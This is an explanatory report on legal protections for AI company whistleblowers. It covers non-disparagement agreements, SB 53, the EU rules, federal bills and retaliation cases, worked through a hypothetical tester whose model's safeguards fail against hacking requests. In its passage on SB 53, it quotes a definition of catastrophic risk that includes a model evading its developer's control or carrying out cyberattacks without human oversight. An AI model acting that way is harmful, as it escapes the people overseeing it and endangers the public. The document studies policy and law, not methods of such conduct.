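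For a while, outsiders couldn't tell which former OpenAI employees were free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement, of whom only five had publicly reported their release. Most people have no reason to announce such a release, so the low count is weak evidence that the others were still bound. The paper's list of former staff included people who had moved to senior posts at the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes. A government that relies on a former OpenAI employee to evaluate OpenAI's models would want to know whether that person is free to criticize the company. In a letter to senators on 31 July, OpenAI said it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2024).

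### The complaint to the SEC

By then, one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors. Its Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits companies from impeding people who want to report possible violations of those laws to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A letter of 1 July 2024 to the SEC's chair made four main allegations about OpenAI's agreements:

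- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) reported that the whistleblowers' lawyers wanted a federal investigation. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

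Senator Grassley (2024) asked how many OpenAI employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and how often the company had agreed. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office asked which document prevails if the employee handbook allows a report that a severance or non-disclosure agreement forbids. The second question matters to anyone relying on a published policy, because the policy offers less protection if a signed contract overrides it.

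The SEC does not appear to have announced any outcome. It usually keeps investigations confidential, so its silence doesn't show whether it dropped the complaint. Past penalties under the rule vary widely. In 2023 the agency fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements. The same year it fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over its employee agreements, an amount that would still be small for OpenAI.

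A finding against OpenAI would also be of limited help to the tester, because the rule protects reports of possible securities violations, such as misleading investors about a model's safety, but not reports that a model is dangerous.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, though without threatening vested equity. In mid-2024, an outsider alleged that some former staff had signed secret agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish then acknowledged that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He also said it would not enforce existing terms against people who raised safety concerns.

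McCandlish also said that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal that they had signed. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it. Anthropic then clarified that it was not denying having offered confidential agreements, and that everyone was now free to disclose them. It later released the former employee from the whole agreement.

The financial pressure at Anthropic was probably much weaker than at OpenAI. Severance is extra money, often a few weeks' or months' pay, and someone who turns it down keeps everything they have already earned. But the secrecy affected outsiders in much the same way, since they could not know which former employees had promised not to criticise the company. Anthropic announced the change only after the allegation, more than a month after the news about OpenAI broke.

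### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta went further by enforcing a non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025, and made allegations about the company's dealings with China and sexual harassment by an executive. Meta said that the book combined old claims with false accusations, and that it had dismissed her in 2017 for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

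Sarah Wynn-Williams's 2017 severance agreement contained a non-disparagement clause, and Meta took the dispute over her memoir, *Careless People*, to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. Within days of publication, an emergency arbitrator found that Meta was likely to win its claim and ordered her to stop promoting the book. He did not decide whether her allegations were true, because a non-disparagement clause can cover true statements. Her publisher was not bound by the order and kept selling the book, which became a bestseller.

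In April 2025 Wynn-Williams testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality". That September the British MP Louise Haigh told Parliament that Meta was seeking $50,000 for each breach of her agreement and that Wynn-Williams was close to bankruptcy. Meta responded that Wynn-Williams had entered the agreement voluntarily and that the company had not yet made her pay anything.

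The case concerns Meta's past conduct as a social media company, not AI safety. But Meta also develops AI models, and an employee there who is offered a similar agreement now has good reason to take it seriously. Enforcement may have helped publicise the book, but that would do little to reassure someone who expects to pay $50,000 per breach.

### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A rival could save months of work by learning how a company trained its model. A description of an unfixed security flaw could help someone steal the model. In the tester's case, publishing the exact requests that defeat the safeguards would let attackers use them before the company could block them. In its January 2026 announcement, OpenAI said it would continue to prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected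 disclosures, and cited national security as a reason.

These arguments support restricting particular facts. The one-in-five figure is much less useful to an attacker than the requests, and an official could act on it without seeing the requests. A confidentiality agreement that treats both alike withholds more information than the security argument justifies.

A company may want a non-disparagement agreement because it worries that a former employee has an incomplete or resentful account of events, and that it can't respond without revealing private information about other staff. Both non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses are also common in severance templates, so a company may include them without intending to hide a danger. These worries are a reasonable case for paying someone extra to end a personal dispute quietly, but a poor one for stopping safety criticism based on public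 facts. They don't justify making people give up the freedom to voice such criticism in order to keep pay they have already earned.

### Trade secret law and its whistleblower immunity

An employee who reveals confidential information may face a claim under trade secret law as well as one for breach of contract. A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that has economic value because it is not generally known. Training methods can clearly qualify, and unpublished test results might.

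The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law in some cases. An employee can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include it in a court filing made under seal, which the public can't read. If she sues over retaliation, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case under similar conditions.

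The tester would only have to suspect that her company had broken the law, not prove it, but she would need to have a law in mind. If she believed that the company had departed from its published safety framework, she could confidentially give the California Attorney General her test results as evidence of a possible violation of SB 53. If she only thought that the safeguards were too weak, the immunity might not apply. In either case, the immunity wouldn't cover a disclosure to a journalist or an independent safety organisation. It also doesn't obviously cover one to a foreign regulator, because the statute lists only federal, state and local officials.

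The immunity concerns liability under trade secret law, so it doesn't by itself stop a company from dismissing an employee. Its text doesn't mention claims for breach of contract, though other statutes can void some silencing clauses. The immunity also doesn't excuse unlawful access to files, so an employee who breaks into a restricted system to collect evidence could still be liable.

Employers must give notice of the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, including those with contractors. A company that omits the notice can still sue, but it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from a person who never received it. This penalty is mild, given that many employees would never otherwise learn of the immunity.

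### The Right to Warn principles and current promises

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared about two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from their non-disparagement clauses. Kokotajlo signed it, and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. The letter asked companies to adopt four principles, which go well beyond removing non-disparagement clauses.

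Under the first, a company would not prohibit criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested financial benefits. OpenAI has largely accepted this through its 2024 promises, but its Raising Concerns Policy mentions neither non-disparagement nor equity. On tender offers, a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change. This is a prediction about people who join competitors, and it doesn't promise the same treatment to people who criticise the company. Anthropic made a clearer commitment in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, that any non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose the clause. The company has rewritten that document several times since, and it can change such a commitment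 without former employees' consent.

The second principle calls for a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Neither company fully provides this. Reports to OpenAI's Integrity Line go only to Compliance, and the policy doesn't cover former employees outside the EU. An Anthropic employee said in 2024 that people could use its reporting software from a personal device even after leaving, but those reports go only to the company and its board. Employees of either company have to contact regulators themselves.

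Under the third principle, a company would support open criticism and let people take concerns to the public as well as to the board, regulators or an independent organisation, as long as they protect trade secrets. OpenAI protects reports to authorities but does not promise the same for public disclosures. Its policy's EU appendix explains when the law may protect them, for example after a regulator has failed to act in time or when the public is in imminent danger. Anthropic's 2024 commitment comes closer to the principle because it covered safety concerns that people raise publicly, but it concerned what contracts forbid, not how managers treat a current employee who speaks to the press.

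The fourth principle, the hardest for companies to accept, would stop them from retaliating against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Neither company has made this promise. OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct, as well as taking documents outside its IT system when the law doesn't protect doing so. It has also dismissed safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

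A company could reasonably object that this principle lets each employee decide when the other processes have failed. The tester might conclude this after a week without a reply, while Compliance was still checking her results. The company could address much of this objection by setting a deadline for its reply and letting an independent body decide whether a disclosure was necessary. It could also list what employees may never publish, such as model weights or working attack methods, without including the one-in-five figure.

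## What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. They may not protect the tester from the hospital example, because her company may be about to release a dangerous model without breaking any law. Legislators have dealt with this gap in two ways. New York and Illinois protect reports of serious danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. The European Union has placed legal duties on AI companies, so a dangerous decision is more likely to be a violation that employees can report. California has done some of both.

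These laws mainly give an employee a claim against the company if it retaliates, and none of them lets her stop a launch. The American laws protect reports to managers and officials but not to journalists.

### California's general law

Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for these companies' employees.

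The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) protects employees of public and private employers who report a problem to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule, but she doesn't have to be right. The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of her job, as it may be for a tester.

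An employer also can't punish an employee because it believes she has reported something or might. This would help the tester if her managers guessed she was the source because only five people knew the one-in-five figure. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court can make the employer pay her legal fees. She can receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to other remedies. That sum is trivial for a frontier AI company, so compensation for lost pay and equity would matter much more.

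The main limit of section 1102.5 is that an employee must believe she is reporting a violation of the law. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model despite tests showing that it can help someone make a biological weapon. If the release broke no law, the section wouldn't protect an employee who warned the government. It also doesn't apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating trade secret confidentiality, and a company could argue that its unpublished test results are trade secrets.

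### What SB 53 adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added separate whistleblower protections at frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its ban on retaliation applies to all of them, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold for publishing a safety framework.

The law protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. The tester probably qualifies, but an engineer on another team who hears about her results probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor. LawAI praised an earlier draft for covering contractors and unpaid advisers, but legislators removed that coverage before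 passing the bill. They also lowered the draft's casualty threshold from 100 people to 50.

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The second option doesn't require a violation, but the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

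- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The tester's finding doesn't fit this definition well. The first category covers help that a model gives to a human, but not help with hacking. The second includes cyberattacks, but only those the model carries out largely by itself. If an attacker gets code from the model and uses it against a hospital, the definition probably doesn't cover the case, no matter how many patients die. If he tells the model to break in and leaves it running unsupervised, the definition may cover it, provided that a single attack, rather than several combined, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

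A colleague who finds that the same model helps with biological weapons in one in five attempts would have a much easier case for protection. The legislature may have had good reasons to prioritize those weapons, but employees can hardly be expected to guess that the law treats the two findings so differently.

The tester could instead try to report a violation of SB 53. The act requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But her company's framework asks only for "adequate" safeguards, and the company could point out that SB 53 requires a framework only for catastrophic risks. It could also say that it hasn't violated anything because it hasn't released the model yet. She needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, but a careful lawyer probably couldn't promise her that a court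 would find she had it.

Employees who aren't covered can also report violations of SB 53, because section 1102.5 protects reports about any statute. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, gives the examples of misleading statements about catastrophic risk and departures from a published safety policy.

SB 53 protects reports to fewer recipients than section 1102.5 does. A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A human resources officer with no safety duties may not qualify. Courts must interpret the act liberally, so they could still protect an employee who wrote to the wrong person, but she would be safer if she also copied in her manager.

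Large developers must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously within the company. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use this channel. Every month, the company must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report.

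These duties set a minimum for the company policies described earlier. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board match what the law requires. OpenAI's policy doesn't include monthly or quarterly updates on safety concerns, but the company must still provide both for any report that qualifies under SB 53. The law doesn't require either update to arrive before a launch, and the tester has only two weeks.

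Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or through a written notice that employees acknowledge each year. AIWI found in its interviews that many insiders didn't know how their employer's reporting system worked, and this requirement should help with that.

If a company retaliates, the employee can sue and recover her legal fees, and SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than in an ordinary case. She can also ask for a temporary order against the company before the case ends. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter her colleagues from using their rights, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Such an order could help her more than compensation several years later. The act's civil penalties of up to $1 million cover failures such as breaching a safety framework, but not retaliation.

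### Laws against silencing contracts

Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stops employees from making protected reports, but it doesn't mention contracts. LawAI thought similar wording in the draft of SB 53 probably wouldn't cover an individual employee's non-disclosure agreement.

The enacted SB 53 fixes this for covered employees. A frontier developer can't enter into or enforce a contract that prevents the reports SB 53 protects, nor can it enter into one that prevents a report protected by section 1102.5. This explicit ban doesn't cover other employees. They may have some help from California's Silenced No More Act, which since 2022 has restricted separation agreements that stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, but that law also depends on the conduct being illegal.

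SB 53 also leaves companies free to restrict public criticism. If the law had applied in 2024, OpenAI could still have asked Daniel Kokotajlo to promise never to criticise the company in the press, though it couldn't have used an exit agreement to keep a covered employee from going to the Attorney General.

Legislators can make such clauses unenforceable or prohibit them. LawAI describes the first option as less controversial and recommends the wording of a federal securities law, under which employees can't waive their rights through any agreement, including one that sends future disputes to arbitration. But research on non-compete clauses suggests that people often obey terms no court would enforce. A prohibition is therefore probably better, because it lets a regulator fine a company for using the clause even if nobody challenges it in court. The SEC already does this for clauses that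 obstruct reports to it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects employees, former employees and many individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must usually try to notify the employer before going to a public body. Courts can order reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees, among other remedies.

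The Illinois Whistleblower Act uses a similar standard. It protects employees with a "good faith belief" that their employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", as quoted by LawAI. They can report to managers or a government agency, and the remedies again include reinstatement and lost pay. According to LawAI, the standard applies to all employees in the state, so someone at an AI company doesn't need to work on safety to be protected.

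The tester would have a good argument under either law. She could name the danger, the people at risk and the failure rate, and she wouldn't have to show that more than 50 people could be hurt in one incident. But most frontier AI employees work in California, where protection for warnings about lawful but dangerous conduct is narrower.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both regulate frontier AI developers, take effect at the start of 2027. Their most certain benefit to whistleblowers is that they create new duties, since the states' general laws protect people who report breaches of them. Kodama and Chen write that RAISE requires more detailed safety frameworks than SB 53 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. More detail makes it easier for an employee to identify a specific promise the company has broken. For someone like the tester, whose company may not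 have broken any promise, the general laws still matter more.

### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group than the American laws do. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former workers. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so the details and remedies vary.

People can report breaches of EU law in the areas the directive lists. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it. They can also report a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely to, which would matter to someone with two weeks until a launch. They can use an internal channel or go straight to a public authority.

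The directive also protects public disclosure in some circumstances. An employee can go to the press if she has reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. She can do so immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. An employer can't use a confidentiality agreement against her if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, and she can't sign these rights away.

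According to Kodama and Chen, these protections apply to reports about the EU's AI Act from August 2026, for employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their most capable models. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how companies can comply, lists cyber offence among those risks and sets no minimum number of deaths. A tester in Dublin could therefore argue that releasing a model with weak protection against hacking requests would breach the AI Act itself. The company might answer that it had reduced the risk enough by other means, such as monitoring accounts, but she would need only reasonable grounds for her belief.

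Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, also commit not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person reasonably believes to be true. This promise doesn't depend on a breach, and its wording isn't limited to employees in Europe. It is much less certain that an employee in San Francisco could enforce it, because companies sign the Code to show regulators that they comply. Meta did not sign the Code and has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

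### The gap in US federal law

Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry or subject at a time, rather than through a general federal statute. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces this practice back to laws such as the Energy Reorganization Act, whose whistleblower protections for nuclear workers date from 1978. The law also protects employees in any industry who complain about workplace safety. There are specific protections for railway and food workers, but none for AI employees.

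Employees whom no whistleblower statute protects may still have a claim under judge-made law. Courts in many states forbid employers to dismiss people for reasons that violate a clear public policy, and firing someone for reporting a danger sometimes counts as a violation. LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict the result, so the possibility of such a claim is a poor basis for deciding whether to risk a job.

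Securities law can help if the employee's concern also affects investors. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the Enron scandal and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, and both protect people who report securities violations. If a company told investors that its model reliably refused hacking requests, the tester's one-in-five result might show that the statement was misleading.

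The two acts treat internal reports differently. Digital Realty Trust dismissed Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation didn't protect him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC.

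Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports, but it mainly covers companies with publicly registered securities and their contractors. It also gives employees only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, whereas Dodd-Frank lets them go directly to court and recover double back pay. An employee who raises a securities concern internally first, as most employers want, could therefore lose Dodd-Frank's stronger protection if the company dismisses her before she contacts the SEC. She can avoid this by reporting to the company and the SEC at the same time, but few people trying to resolve a problem quietly will think of that.

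### The bills in Congress

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, regardless of its revenue or how much computing power it uses. It would protect them whether they report to their managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress. This avoids the problem in *Digital Realty*, where the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

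The bill protects reports about security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and about "AI violations". An AI violation can be a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The tester's report would therefore be stronger if it covered both the failure rate and her manager's decision to accept it. If the company was already fixing the problem, it could argue that it was responding appropriately.

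A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't decided within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal jury. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay, compensation, and legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

AIWI supports the bill but notes that it protects only employees and contractors. An outside evaluator who tests a model without pay might not be protected.

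The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill. As of June 2026, however, the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025) still listed the latest action as the bill's referral to that committee on the day Grassley introduced it. A House version was also in committee.

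In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The amendment had not been adopted when they wrote that August. They credited it with extending protection to contractors, though Grassley's original bill already did so.

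The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would also protect whistleblowers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says it would cover employees and contractors who report violations of "federal AI law", with remedies much like those in Grassley's bill. The summary doesn't mention dangers that break no law. The draft may still cover them, because DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says it incorporates whistleblower provisions from earlier bipartisan bills, and Grassley's bill defines a violation to include an unaddressed danger.

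The wording matters because the draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically target AI model development. DLA Piper thinks this could include the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. General whistleblower laws such as section 1102.5 would survive, but SB 53's protections might not. A covered employee in California could then become eligible for double back pay but lose her right to monthly updates, and perhaps her protection for reporting catastrophic risks even when no law has been broken. Trahan's office says the draft would turn the leading state whistleblower protections into national standards, but that is accurate only if the final text keeps SB 53's protection for reports of danger.

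In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they developed as part of the same project. The announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), describes audits, incident reports and a uniform national standard but doesn't mention whistleblowers. The sponsors may have left whistleblower protections for another bill.

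The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could still help the tester indirectly. It defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of dangers. A model that helps a human attack many hospitals at once might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the Act, which would make it easier to argue that a company with weak safeguards had broken the law.

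One of the bill's sponsors wanted a committee to take it up in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to two committees in July. Even committee approval might not have led to a quick vote. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

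### How the tester would fare

The table assumes that the tester works where each law applies and reports the weak safeguards before the launch to a recipient that the law lists.

| Law or proposal | Would it protect her? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Probably not | Whether she can point to a law that the company is breaking |
| California, SB 53 | Doubtful | Whether the model could harm more than 50 people in a largely unsupervised attack, or the company has departed from its framework |
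| New York, section 740 | Probably | Whether the danger is substantial and specific |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Probably | Whether she believes in good faith that it is |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Probably | Whether weak safeguards would breach the AI Act |
| Current US federal law | Almost certainly not | Whether the company has also misled investors |
| Grassley's bill and the defence bill amendment | Probably, if enacted | Whether the company failed to respond appropriately |
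| Great American AI Act draft | Unclear | Whether a "violation" includes a danger that breaks no law |

### How broad protection should be

The drawback of a broad standard is that people can describe almost any disagreement about a launch as a danger. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor performance could send a vague warning and later call her dismissal retaliation. Companies might then hesitate to dismiss people even when they have good reason to.

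The words "substantial and specific" exclude many such cases. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have worked under this standard for decades, and that courts haven't required an imminent catastrophe. In cases brought by Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The tester can address each point reasonably well. She has measured how often the safeguards fail, the launch is two weeks away, and patients can die when a hospital loses its computers. A colleague who says only that the company is moving too fast would probably not meet the standard.

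SB 53's numerical threshold may be harder for an employee to apply, even though it looks more precise. The tester can judge whether her evidence is specific, but she can't know whether a future attack would injure 40 people or 60, or how closely the attacker would supervise the model. These laws are meant to encourage people to speak before harm occurs, so a test they can apply with the facts they have has a large advantage.

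LawAI raises a more serious worry, that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would protect harmful ones too. A company could hire a rival's employee to obtain the rival's secrets, or an employee could publish details that help other people reproduce a dangerous capability. If companies are worried about secrets, LawAI suggests limiting protection to reports made to a designated government office.

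It seems sensible for the law to be generous about which dangers employees can report and stricter about who can receive the details. A mistaken publication can't be undone, whereas a mistaken report to an official who can keep a secret takes some staff time and perhaps leads to an unnecessary inquiry. But allowing reports to only one office would be too strict, because one slow or uninterested agency could then block every warning. Grassley's bill allows reports to several authorities and to Congress, and the EU's rules provide for public disclosure as a further option when officials don't act.

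A broad standard would also need a matching change to the federal trade secret immunity, which covers only reports of suspected violations of law. In Illinois today, the tester might be protected from being fired for telling the state about a danger, but her company could threaten to sue her over the test results she attached.

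## When employees say they were punished

A company rarely tells an employee that it is dismissing her for raising a concern. Suppose the tester reports the one-in-five failure rate to Compliance, and a month later the company dismisses her for copying test results to a personal laptop. She calls this retaliation, while the company says it is enforcing its security rules. Her former teammates have to decide what to believe without the records that a court could order both sides to produce.

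Five public disputes at Google, OpenAI and xAI follow roughly this pattern. No court appears to have decided whether any of them involved unlawful retaliation.

### What the employee has to prove

A retaliation claim generally has four parts. The tester must show that:

- she made a disclosure that the law protects
- her employer knew about it
- her employer then did something that seriously harmed her position at work
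- the disclosure helped cause that harm

The first part is a particular problem in AI, where many dangers don't involve breaking the law. The tester could prove that her managers fired her for speaking up and still lose her case if what she reported was legal.

The second part is difficult for people who report anonymously. If the tester's managers never learn that she made the report, they can't punish her for it. But if they guess, she has to prove that they did, though in California she only has to prove that they suspected her.

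Dismissal easily satisfies the third part. Leaving her out of one launch meeting probably wouldn't, but taking away most of her work might. The two sides usually disagree most about the fourth part, the causal link, because it depends on what managers were thinking.

### How courts handle mixed motives

Managers can have more than one reason for dismissing someone. The tester may have copied files to her laptop, and her manager may also have been glad of an excuse to get rid of her.

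Section 1102.6 of California's Labor Code sets out a two-step test for these claims. The employee must first show that her protected report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in her dismissal (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. SB 53 uses the same test.

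Courts often explain the "clear and convincing" standard as "highly probable". If a jury thought there was a 60% chance that the company would have fired the tester over the laptop alone, the company would win under the ordinary standard but should lose under this one.

The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that employees don't have to prove the employer's stated reason was a pretext, a false reason that hides the real one. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong colours so the company wouldn't have to buy it back. He reported this to an ethics hotline, and PPG later dismissed him, citing his poor sales. A federal trial court rejected his claim because he couldn't show that the sales figures were a pretext, but under the correct test he could have won even if his sales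 were poor.

Since 2024, California law has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected acts, although the employer can rebut the presumption.

The federal rule for reports of securities fraud is very similar. In 2012, the Swiss bank UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities. He had told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew his research. UBS said it was cutting staff for financial reasons. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that an employee suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act must show that whistleblowing contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer acted with "retaliatory intent". The employer must then meet the same clear and convincing standard as in California.

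A manager can punish someone without feeling hostility. The tester's manager might sincerely think she would be happier on another team after the tension her report caused. If the move seriously damaged her career, her report would still have contributed to the move.

California's rule is still more useful to most AI employees, because it covers more kinds of violation and more companies. Some other federal laws require employees to prove more. Under the main federal civil rights law, for example, an employee who says she was fired for opposing discrimination has to prove that she would have kept her job if she hadn't complained.

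### Timnit Gebru at Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020, Google told her to withdraw a research paper about the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. The paper discussed several problems, including the models' energy use and the biases they learn from training data.

Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that if Google didn't meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising how the company treated women and minority staff. In early December, a manager replied that Google was accepting her resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of her email to the group were inconsistent with what the company expected of a manager.

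Gebru said that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. He said the paper had arrived a day before its deadline and ignored relevant research. They therefore disagreed partly about whether there had been an adverse act at all. Google's claim that she resigned seems weak, since Gebru had offered to leave later under certain conditions and the company ended her job at once.

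Her paper would have given her little legal protection, because it didn't report a violation of law. The email might have given her more, because complaints about discrimination can be protected and the manager cited it in writing as a reason for acting immediately. Google could have argued that it objected to how she addressed her colleagues, not to the complaint. A court would have had to separate the two, which is difficult when both are in the same email.

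That December, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised that Gebru's departure had made some employees doubt their place at the company, and promised a review. The review ended in February 2021. Google changed how it handles some departures but did not publish the findings. Gebru later founded an independent research institute and doesn't appear to have sued.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

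*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo, April 2024) reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Silicon UK noted that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it wasn't clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

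Aschenbrenner gave his account two months later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with some board members and received a formal warning. He said the alleged leak was a document on safety planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing sensitive details. He also said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

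If OpenAI did tell him that, the statement would be unusually good evidence of a contributing factor. That evidence would matter even if he had broken the rules on confidential documents, because the company would then have to show that it would have dismissed him for the leak alone.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that, more than a week after the interview, OpenAI had not responded, and warned readers that they had heard only one side. In July 2024 a spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI had dealt with the security incident and told its board about it before he joined.

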